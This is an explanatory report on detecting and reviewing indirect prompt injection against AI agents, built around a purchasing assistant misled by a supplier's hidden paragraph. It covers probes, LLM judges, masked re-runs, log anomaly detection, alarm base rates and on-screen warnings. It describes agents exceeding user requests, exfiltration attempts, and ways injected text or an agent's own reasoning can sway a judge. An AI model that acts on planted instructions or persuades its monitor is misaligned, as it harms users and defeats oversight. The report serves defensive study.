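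A probe is a small classifier that looks inside the assistant's model for signs of how the model reacts to a page. A content classifier judges the page without this information. As the model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the probe takes as its input.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built probes to detect "task drift", which is when a document changes what the model takes its task to be. For the purchasing assistant, the method would work like this:

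1. The software gives the model only the employee's request and saves the activations at the last token.
2. It gives the model the request followed by Birch's page and saves the activations at the last token again.
3. It subtracts the first set from the second. For layer $l$, with activations $h_l$, the difference is

$\Delta_l = h_l(\text{request and page}) - h_l(\text{request})$

4. A linear classifier turns the difference into a score:

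$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \Delta_l + b)}}$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on clean and poisoned documents. The model's task stays the same if the page only supplies facts for the comparison, but an injected instruction adds a second task, and the probe learns to detect that addition in the activations.

Abdelnabi and colleagues created more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting extra tasks into some of the paragraphs. The tasks inserted for training were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test set added malicious instructions and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, neither of which the probes had seen in training. The probes reached an AUC above 0.99 on six models. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless example, so 0.5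 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high AUC shows that the scores separate the two groups well, but an operator still needs to know how many attacks the probe catches at a low false alarm rate. How well a probe works can also depend on its training data. Liu cites work by Fomin, who trained probes on 18 datasets and found that they did worse on a dataset left out of training than on new examples from the datasets used in training.

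The probe's main advantage is that it takes into account how the model interprets a sentence. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a question phrased as a direct instruction triggered the probe more than the same question occurring naturally in the text. The probe's signal became much weaker when the prompt strongly warned that the text contained instructions the model should ignore.

They regard any instruction that a model takes from a document, even a harmless one, as a security failure. A probe trained on this definition could flag Cedar's page because of its separate order form. The method leaves the model unchanged and adds little computation but, as with AT2, the operator needs access to the model's internal calculations.

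### Asking a second model to judge the action

When the agent proposes an action, an operator can also ask a second LLM, called a judge, whether the action fits the user's request. If the employee asked for a comparison and the assistant tries to email the inbox to an outside address, the judge can flag the action without having detected any attack on Birch's page.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, is a judge of this kind. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, its prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by the user's objective and the agent's record so far, including its written reasoning. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and a travel page contains an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first. If it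 misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck can stop the agent once it starts summarising the chat history instead of planning the trip.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck, with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. Adding Prompt Guard 2 lowered this to 1.75%, and the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, which The Daily Pac calls a modest drop. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental", although Meta was already using the LlamaFirewall toolkit in production.

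Judges are slower than small classifiers because they are full-sized LLMs. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a judge that runs before each tool call and again on the result. The judge returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action doesn't fit the user's goal, and raises a flag above a threshold such as 0.7. A typical check took about 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 4 seconds with GPT-5. An agent that makes 20 tool calls would therefore wait about a minute for its 40 checks with GPT-4.1 mini.

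GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6% of the bad cases in OpenAI's test at a 1% false alarm rate, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none. But OpenAI wrote the test cases itself, and its published example is easy: a user asks for a meeting, and the agent also looks up bank accounts. Two smaller judges that Liu tried on the agent benchmarks caught 54% to 78% of attacks at the same false alarm rate.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects which injections it catches. Liu asked the judges whether a tool result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. On BIPIA, one of the judges caught 1% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu notes that a prompt that also asked about changes to the answer might catch more of them, but that its effect on false alarms is unknown.

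### Running the agent again without the request

The counterfactual tests in attribution remove a suspect page and keep the user's request, whereas *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the request and keeps the page. Zhu, Yang and colleagues reasoned that an agent under an attacker's control no longer depends much on what the user asked, so it should propose the same action even without the request.

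Suppose the white paragraph told AI models to order 500 boxes from Birch. MELON would catch the order in three steps:

1. In the original run, the assistant reads the request for a comparison and the suppliers' pages, and proposes an order for 500 boxes.
2. In the masked run, the same model reads the same pages, but a neutral prompt replaces the request. It asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. The model again proposes the order.
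3. The software compares the two proposals and stops the order before it goes through.

If the pages contained no instructions, the masked run would normally produce only a summary, with no tool call to match.

Two calls can have the same purpose but slightly different wording, so MELON compares their embeddings. For calls $c$ and $k$ with embeddings $\phi(c)$ and $\phi(k)$, the similarity is

$\text{sim}(c, k) = \frac{\phi(c) \cdot \phi(k)}{|\phi(c)| \, |\phi(k)|}$

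A value above 0.8 raises an alarm. For emails, MELON compares only the recipient, not the message. It also stores every call from the masked run, because in the original run the agent may work on the user's task for several steps before it follows the injection.

MELON doesn't raise an alarm just because the masked run proposes a tool call, because many injections don't affect the original run, and stopping the agent for those would interrupt work that was going well.

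Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four styles of attack. It cut the share of successful attacks from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, from 15.78% to 0.95% with o3-mini, and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, although it can run at the same time as the first. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 68.04% of its tasks with MELON and 80.41% without it.

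MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Because the action comes from that source, the agent proposes it in the masked run too. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks because nobody has verified the instructions. That is a fair warning, but MELON would still block the order when the employee asks the assistant to follow Cedar's ordering instructions.

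Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON misses these attacks because it compares only tool calls, and it would also miss Birch's original white paragraph. Comparing the written answers as well doesn't solve this, since the two runs produce different text even when they follow the same injection. In one test, adding the text to the comparison raised the share of successful attacks from 0.95% to 17.33%.

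### Comparing a session with earlier ones

The checks so far examine one session at a time. An operator with months of logs can also ask whether a session is unusual for this particular firm. A baseline is a summary of normal activity, calculated from sessions that the operator believes were harmless. An anomaly score measures how far something new lies from the baseline. A common version is

$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$

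where $x$ is the new measurement, $\mu$ is its usual average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which describes how much it normally varies. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis, describes the usual procedure as dividing the log into sessions or time windows, converting each into a form such as an embedding, and calculating a score.

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the distance between a new text's embedding and those of earlier harmless texts. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the embeddings of paragraphs from past supplier pages centre on (2, 3), and their distances from that centre have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

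| New paragraph | Embedding | Distance from centre | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's false claim about punctual deliveries | (2.6, 3.8) | 1 | (1 − 1) / 0.5 = 0 |
| Birch's white paragraph | (5, 7) | 5 | (5 − 1) / 0.5 = 8 |
| First page about food-safety certificates | (6, 6) | 5 | (5 − 1) / 0.5 = 8 |

The score catches the white paragraph, but it gives the same result for the page about certificates, which the employee opened because the firm had started packing food. The false claim scores 0 because suppliers' pages often claim punctual delivery. An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar something is, so it is high for legitimate new work and low for an attack that resembles ordinary work.

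The operator can add the certificates to the baseline after checking them. But if software updates the baseline automatically, an injection that appears on enough pages also counts as normal.

Another check looks for a document that suddenly appears in unrelated searches, which Zhang and colleagues call a "sinkhole document". Suppose the firm's staff search a shared document store through the assistant, and a typical document is among the top results in 1% of searches. In 200 searches, it should appear about twice, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 1.4$. One day Birch's brochure appears in 58 of 200 searches, including questions about holiday pay and broken printers. Its anomaly score is (58 − 2) / 1.4 = 40.

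A single search would not have revealed this, because one odd result could be an accident. But a new staff handbook that covers both holiday pay and printers could also score 40. And if Birch's brochure appeared only in searches about packaging, it would go unnoticed while influencing every comparison that mattered to Birch.

### Anomaly detection on agents' logs

Recent detectors examine the sequence of an agent's steps as well as individual texts. *TraceAegis* (2025) includes a benchmark of thousands of normal and abnormal behaviours in healthcare and corporate purchasing. *TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent's run periodically and lets it continue only if the steps so far look valid.

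*DriftNet* (2026) uses only the log. It converts each step into an embedding and adds four measurements that help show whether an action targets a recipient with no known connection to the user. A small neural network then labels each step as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as a failed injection. These labels would let an operator distinguish sessions in which the assistant obeyed the white paragraph from those in which it read the paragraph but ignored it. DriftNet learns from labelled attacks, so it does more than compare sessions with a baseline.

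An unusual session may also have nothing to do with security. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that look for safety risks from those that look for execution failures, and some look for both. If the ordering tool breaks and the assistant tries it ten times, the session is abnormal, but a team other than security should look into it.

Published tests show little about how well these detectors work when conditions change. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven works on the subject, including those behind DriftNet, TrajAD, TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry. Eight tested some limited form of change, such as tasks or types of anomaly absent from training, and three tested none. Five partly tested whether a detector built on one benchmark works on another, and six didn't test this.

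### When the judge reads the attack

The judge is also an LLM, so if it reads Birch's untrusted page, the page could influence it as well as the assistant. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that earlier research found judges surprisingly easy to attack. It examines a partial remedy, presenting the untrusted text to the judge as the result of a tool call. But it also cites experiments in which models still mostly treated text written in a user's style as a user's message, even inside markers for tool results.

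However, hiding the text from the judge can make its decisions worse. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a judge called Jev on Tensor Trust, a benchmark in which a model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code. Without the person's input, Jev couldn't distinguish a correct reply from a successful attack, and its F1 score at the standard threshold was 0.095. Including the input raised the F1 score to 0.716 but lowered Jev's AUC by 0.038 from 0.953. The paper attributes this drop to the attacker's text influencing the judge.

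Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a judge decides whether actions can go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations. If instructions in a file lead the agent to try to send passwords to an outside web address, the judge can still detect the attempt and that the user didn't ask for it, even though it never receives the file. Withholding the explanations also prevents the agent from persuading the judge that the user had "implicitly approved" an action.

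When Anthropic added the tool results and explanations back, the judge became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The judge caught the most dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The judge works in two stages to save time. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. It then reasons at length only about the actions that the first stage would block. The first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, usually because the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

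A separate check scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds a likely injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. Such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without these safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the judge added.

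### What the judge can no longer see

A judge that sees only the request and the proposed action can't determine where the action's details came from. Suppose the employee tells the assistant to pay Cedar's latest invoice, and the assistant proposes a payment of £600 to a certain bank account. The account number might come from Cedar's real invoice or from a forged one, but the tool call would look the same either way. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of provenance as a tradeoff for resistance to injection.

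*SPILLWAY* (2026) deals with the same problem when a user asks an agent to send a report to an address in some meeting notes. A fixed rule refuses any recipient who doesn't appear in the request. A judge then reviews the refusal and overturns it only if it finds that the task implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content. The software doesn't consult the judge if the recipient appears in text that an earlier filter removed as suspicious. Without that filter, the judge approved a payment to an attacker's account because the user had said "pay the bill".

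*ScopeJudge* (2026) compares judges that receive different amounts of an agent's history. Two versions receive no tool results, which protects them from injected text. The fullest version receives everything human graders used to decide the correct answers, so the protected versions have to reach the same answers with less evidence.

An operator can restore some of that evidence without showing the judge any untrusted text. Anthropic later gave its judge facts about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the judge then missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. For the payment to Cedar, the operator could use ordinary code to inform the judge that the account number came from an email and doesn't match the one in the firm's supplier records.

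Even a proposed action can contain an attacker's claims. If the assistant emails a colleague a summary of Birch's page, the tool call includes the text of the email, so a judge that reads the call may read Birch's claims in the assistant's wording. The operator could show the judge only the recipient and the type of message, but the judge would then miss any confidential information in the text.

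The original comparison gives such a judge almost no evidence of a problem. The employee asked for a recommendation, and the assistant searched the inbox and gave one, so every action fits the request. A judge would need the warehouse emails to detect the missing complaints. An operator could give it those emails and the finished comparison, but not the suppliers' pages, and ask whether the comparison leaves out any complaint. The judge would then receive the white paragraph only if the assistant had copied it into its answer, but anyone who can email the employee could still try to influence the result.

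## How accurate are the alarms, and how many can people review?

A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless interactions can still produce mostly false alarms. The proportion of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, the share of all interactions that are attacks. When attacks are rare, 1% of the harmless interactions can far outnumber them.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

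Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Flagged attacks then make up a share $bd$ of all interactions, and flagged harmless interactions make up a share $(1-b)f$. Bayes' rule gives the precision, the share of flagged interactions that are real attacks:

$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$

The table applies this to a million interactions a day, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

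| Base rate | Attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every attack would add only ten true alarms and increase precision to 1.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase precision to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms among 999,900 harmless interactions, a false alarm rate of about 0.009%.

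*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that looks for intruders in computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

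Axelsson then assumed a small computer installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with a 70% detection rate would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such systems far more than the detection rate does.

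An operator also has to check what a published false alarm rate counts. The purchasing assistant reads three web pages and two emails for one comparison. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each text, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$1 - (1 - 0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$

A million comparisons would then produce about 49,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Liu measured this effect on AgentDojo, where the detector Wolf Defender flagged only 0.9% of harmless tool results, but 3.1% of the tasks had at least one such false alarm.

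### How common are injections on the web?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the first large counts of prompt injections on the web. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches using both grouping and manual review.

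| | Keyword matches | Confirmed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 27,860 | 12,075 |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 |
| Hosts | 999 | 285 |

About 1 page in 124,000 was a confirmed case. If each of a million interactions included one page chosen at random from this sample, about eight would contain a planted instruction. The detector from the earlier table would raise seven true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

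The study's headline total of 15,387 injections is higher because it includes another 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Khodayari and colleagues searched these only for matching pages, so the results help show what injections look like but can't be used to calculate how common injections are.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their keyword search misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. A site could also show an injection only to AI agents and serve the archive a clean page. How often an assistant encounters injections also depends on which sites it visits. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites overall, but shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates even among popular sites. The study doesn't cover private email, where an attacker can target a particular firm.

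The base rate also depends on what the operator counts as an attack. Across all three sources, 4,093 of the planted instructions were meant to protect data, for example by forbidding AI systems to reuse a biography, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521 were meant to improve someone's reputation, as Birch's white paragraph is, and 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

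Planted text also doesn't always lead to a successful attack. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages with different injections, each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was given as plain text, and in 1.1% when it was given as original code or a structured snapshot. The rate was 0.2% for the raw server response, but a quarter of those runs didn't complete, mostly because the input was too long. The test covered only summaries, so the rates could differ for an agent that places orders.

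Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found that most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles explaining injections. It therefore had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. The number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude experiments or pranks. Google didn't publish the number of pages, so readers can't calculate a base rate from the increase.

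### Check Point's figure of nearly 1%

The security company Check Point reports a much higher figure. Its *AI Security Report 2026* states that detections of long malicious texts in its customers' traffic rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, "approaching 1% of everything observed". The company takes the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, because long texts are more typical of injections in web pages and documents.

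It is unclear what the 1% is a share of. A web summary by Check Point Research describes it as a share of "observed prompts", but the chart in the full report plots a "median detection rate" separately for short and long texts, which suggests the figure may be a share of long texts only. The report doesn't explain what the median is taken over, how many texts the company examined or how often its detector is wrong.

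The detector's errors could change the conclusion entirely. The share of traffic that a detector flags, $q$, includes both true and false alarms:

$q = bd + (1-b)f$

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the real base rate:

$b = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$

Suppose a detector flags exactly 1% of the traffic and catches 90% of attacks.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11% |
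| 0.1% | 1.00% |
| 0.5% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 0% |

With a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would flag this much traffic even if there were no attacks. Check Point's detector may have a much lower rate, but its figure can't be used as a base rate without the missing numbers.

The fivefold rise is harder to explain by a constant false alarm rate, but a change in the traffic could have contributed. Check Point notes that prompts included more web pages, documents and tool results over this period, and false alarm rates can vary widely with the type of text. In Liu's tests, the detector ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of tool results from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench.

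### What a single score hides

Vendors and researchers often summarise a detector's performance in one number. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least informative such number when attacks are rare. With one attack per 10,000 interactions, the detector from the first table is 99.0% accurate, while a program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate.

The F1 score depends on the mix of attacks and harmless examples in the test. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 score of 0.94. In traffic with one attack per 10,000 interactions, its F1 score would be 0.018.

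AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages the detection rate over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, including many that no operator would accept. False alarm rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A detector can therefore have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at the false alarm rates an operator would accept.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested two detectors that both had an AUC of about 0.93. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one caught 10% of the attacks and the other caught 51%. The exact percentages are unreliable because each test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm would have exceeded the 1% limit.

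Liu found a similar effect on a larger set, with 585 harmless and 432 injected tool results. Giving a small detector called Sheltron the user's request as an extra input raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91, but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. An operator choosing between the two settings by AUC would therefore have picked the one that catches fewer injections at that false alarm rate. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the detector may not have been designed for it.

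### Low false alarm rates and unfamiliar data

*PromptShield*, a 2025 paper that introduces a detector of the same name, argues for judging detectors by their performance at low false alarm rates. The paper reports that Meta's original PromptGuard, a predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts at its default threshold. At that rate, a million harmless interactions a day would produce 29,000 false alarms a day. The table compares this result with two evaluations from 2026.

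| Evaluation | Detector | Test data | False alarm rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptShield* | PromptGuard | Mixed injections | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| Akinrele and Gowda | DeBERTa | Similar to its training data | 1% | 74.4% |
| Akinrele and Gowda | DeBERTa | Harmful requests from other datasets | 1% | 33.7% |
| Akinrele and Gowda | RoBERTa with added rules | Injections from another dataset | 5% | 30.5% |
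| Liu | Sheltron | AgentDojo | 1% | 20.1% |
| Liu | Sheltron | τ-bench | 1% | 95.2% |

Akinrele and Gowda trained two small language models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, as detectors. DeBERTa caught less than half as many attacks on the unfamiliar data, although that set contained openly harmful requests rather than injections. Sheltron's results differ even more between two benchmarks that imitate agents at work. Liu found that, in general, a detector's rank for catching attacks on one of these benchmarks was a poor guide to its rank on the other, but its rank for false alarms was much more consistent.

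Harmless text about security is particularly hard for detectors to classify. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on harmless prompts that resemble injections. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on data similar to its training set, yet it flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on those prompts at any threshold.

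Shire and Kim also added harmless lookalikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar handmade examples but left many on the prompts from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure of a third does not estimate the rate in everyday traffic. The purchasing assistant would rarely process such text, but an assistant for a company's security team might process it all day.

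None of these tests uses nearly enough examples to establish a false alarm rate of 0.009%. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, describes setting each detector's threshold with 100 harmless queries, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless examples, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. No false alarms in 100 examples would therefore show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.009% would take more than 33,000 examples without a false alarm.

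Real traffic gives an operator plenty of harmless examples for estimating the false alarm rate. If the detector flags 500 of a million interactions, its false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, even if every alarm was false. The detection rate is harder to measure because the operator doesn't know how many attacks the detector missed. Detectors also do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu treats detection rates measured on fixed attacks as upper limits.

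### From alarms to staff

The number of reviewers an operator needs depends on the number of alarms and the time each takes. For $N$ interactions a day, $m$ minutes per alert and $T$ working minutes per reviewer,

$\text{reviewers} = \frac{N \left( bd + (1-b)f \right) m}{T}$

The next table assumes a million interactions, a 90% detection rate and an eight-hour day spent entirely on alerts. The minutes per alert are also assumptions. A reviewer might recognise the white paragraph as an injection in two minutes, but would also have to read the emails to find out whether the comparison left out complaints.

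| Base rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Reviewers at 2 minutes | At 5 minutes | At 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,089 | 42 | 105 | 315 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 18,900 | 79 | 197 | 591 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% | 180 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

At five minutes per alert, a reviewer can check 96 a day. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% false alarm rate, on average fewer than one of those 96 would be a real attack. An operator with two reviewers could raise the threshold until the detector produced about 190 alerts a day, but the detector would then catch fewer than 90% of attacks. The evaluations above don't show how many fewer, because their lowest false alarm rate is 1%.

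Hiring more reviewers doesn't stop them from ignoring alarms when too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but cited studies of people who monitor power stations, factories and ships. These suggested that most people would distrust a system if as few as half of its alarms were false. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms at that rate, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

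The purchasing firm has a much easier task. If it produces a thousand comparisons a year and hidden text distorts five, a detector with the same rates would raise four or five true alarms and about ten false ones. One employee could investigate all of them properly, checking the original pages and emails.

Reviewers should work from the saved copies. About three months after the October crawl, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages that had injections in their HTML. The injected text had disappeared in about a third of cases. A reviewer who opened only the live page might have dismissed a true alarm.

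### Grouping, ranking and sampling

Grouping alerts about the same text lets a reviewer assess them with one decision. If 300 employees' assistants read Birch's page, the detector may raise 300 alerts about the same paragraph, which a reviewer needs to judge only once. The operator still has to check all 300 sessions for a distorted comparison. False alarms repeat too, so a reviewer could clear every identical copy of a harmless confirmation message at once.

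Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches by their wording, the surrounding text and their place in the page. Their 15,387 confirmed injections came from 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. But 144 templates appeared only once, and an attack aimed at one firm would probably use a rare template. Groups also need to be narrow, because a wrong decision about a group affects every alert in it, and the same sentence may be an example in a security article and an instruction on a supplier's page.

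Operators can rank alerts so that people review the most important ones first. Khodayari and colleagues gave priority to hidden text and text addressed to an LLM. An operator could also rank an alert about a pending order above one about a comparison that nobody has used yet. The detector's score can help rank alerts, but a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda cite research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident. A score learned from a balanced training set also doesn't account for the base rate of attacks in the operator's own traffic.

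A second automated check can shorten the queue before people review it. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. The second stage of Anthropic's judge reduced false alarms by a similar amount. The 10,089 alerts would shrink to 81 true and about 500 false ones, raising the precision from 0.9% to 14%. At five minutes per alert, six reviewers could handle them instead of 105. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both mistake a security article for an attack, the second won't remove the false alarm.

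The operator also has to decide what happens while an alert waits for review. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in older systems, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting might be acceptable for a saved note if the assistant can't use it in the meantime, but an order may go through before anyone reviews it.

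Reviewers can estimate the whole system's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, by investigating a random sample. If 190 of 400 sampled alerts are real, the precision is about 48%, give or take five percentage points. The sample has to be random because the top-ranked alerts should contain a higher share of real attacks than the rest. Khodayari and colleagues had reviewers check 200 random entries from each other's work, which can reveal when people apply different standards.

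Random samples of unflagged interactions are much less informative when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector misses ten attacks a day among almost 990,000 unflagged interactions. Reviewers who examined a random 1,000 of these interactions would have about a 1% chance of finding a missed attack. An operator can instead plant harmless test injections in copies of real pages and count how many the detector flags, but this measures detection only for attacks like the planted ones.

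## How are suspicious outputs marked on screen, and do people notice?

The operator's reviewers work from a queue of alerts, but the purchasing employee has only the assistant's screen, so a warning needs to appear there before an order to Birch goes out. In 2023 OWASP advised highlighting doubtful responses but didn't specify what to highlight or how. A visual mark can be a label, colour, icon, banner or dialog, and how useful it is depends largely on what the developer attaches it to.

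| Attached to | Example for the purchasing assistant | What the employee can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature | A risk label beside the setting for web access | Web pages can contain injections |
| A whole response | A banner above the comparison | Something was wrong with at least one source |
| A passage | A link to Birch's page after "very reliable" | Birch made this claim about itself |
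| A proposed action | A dialog before the order goes out | The supplier's name came from a comparison that drew on Birch's page |

### Features and whole responses

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard label, "Elevated Risk", for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the programming assistant Codex. In Codex, the label appears on the settings screen where developers turn on internet access. Text beside it explains what the setting changes, what risks it brings and when it is appropriate. The announcement also introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts risky features instead of labelling them.

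The icon for OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label is an exclamation mark inside a shield. The most common reason for the label is the risk of prompt injection, according to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*. OpenAI offers the labelled features without its usual warranties and may remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

A feature label can help someone decide whether to turn a feature on, but it gives no information about a particular answer. A label beside the purchasing assistant's web setting would look the same whether or not Birch's page contained the white paragraph. The employee might also have seen the label only once, months before the comparison.

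Google's guidance for administrators lists two notices that Gemini displays about a particular request. Gemini displays "A security risk was identified and blocked" if every email or document in the request looks suspicious, or if the conversation contains an injection. It displays "Some content was excluded for security reasons" if only some of the emails or documents look suspicious.

Neither wording names the source. An employee who read the second notice above a comparison wouldn't know whether the software had excluded Birch's page, Cedar's page or a colleague's email. The employee needs to know because the exclusion itself can distort the answer. If the detector wrongly flagged the two warehouse emails, the comparison would leave out the late deliveries, just as Birch wanted, and the employee would have no reason to look for them.

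### Passages

ChatGPT and NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents, both mark passages by source, using citation links in the answer that lead to documents in a side panel (*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, 2026).

These links don't show which passages are most likely to be wrong, and the reader still has to check whether the source supports the claim. The model may also cite a source it didn't rely on, and the links can't reveal a complaint the model left out.

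Experiments suggest that source marks change people's opinions more easily than their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about scientific papers with evidence from those papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text about as much. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly.

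Marks can also reassure people too much. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in an answer to the same facts in the question. The highlights helped people check answers faster but made them more likely to accept an answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, though trust usually fell once people checked the references.

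In the eight-person test of BLIP, Lin and colleagues found that long evidence was hard to interpret even after the software had cut everything unnecessary. One participant suggested highlighting the sentences that correspond to each part of the answer. Another trusted evidence more when it shared keywords with the question. That habit is risky when a supplier can choose the keywords on its own page.

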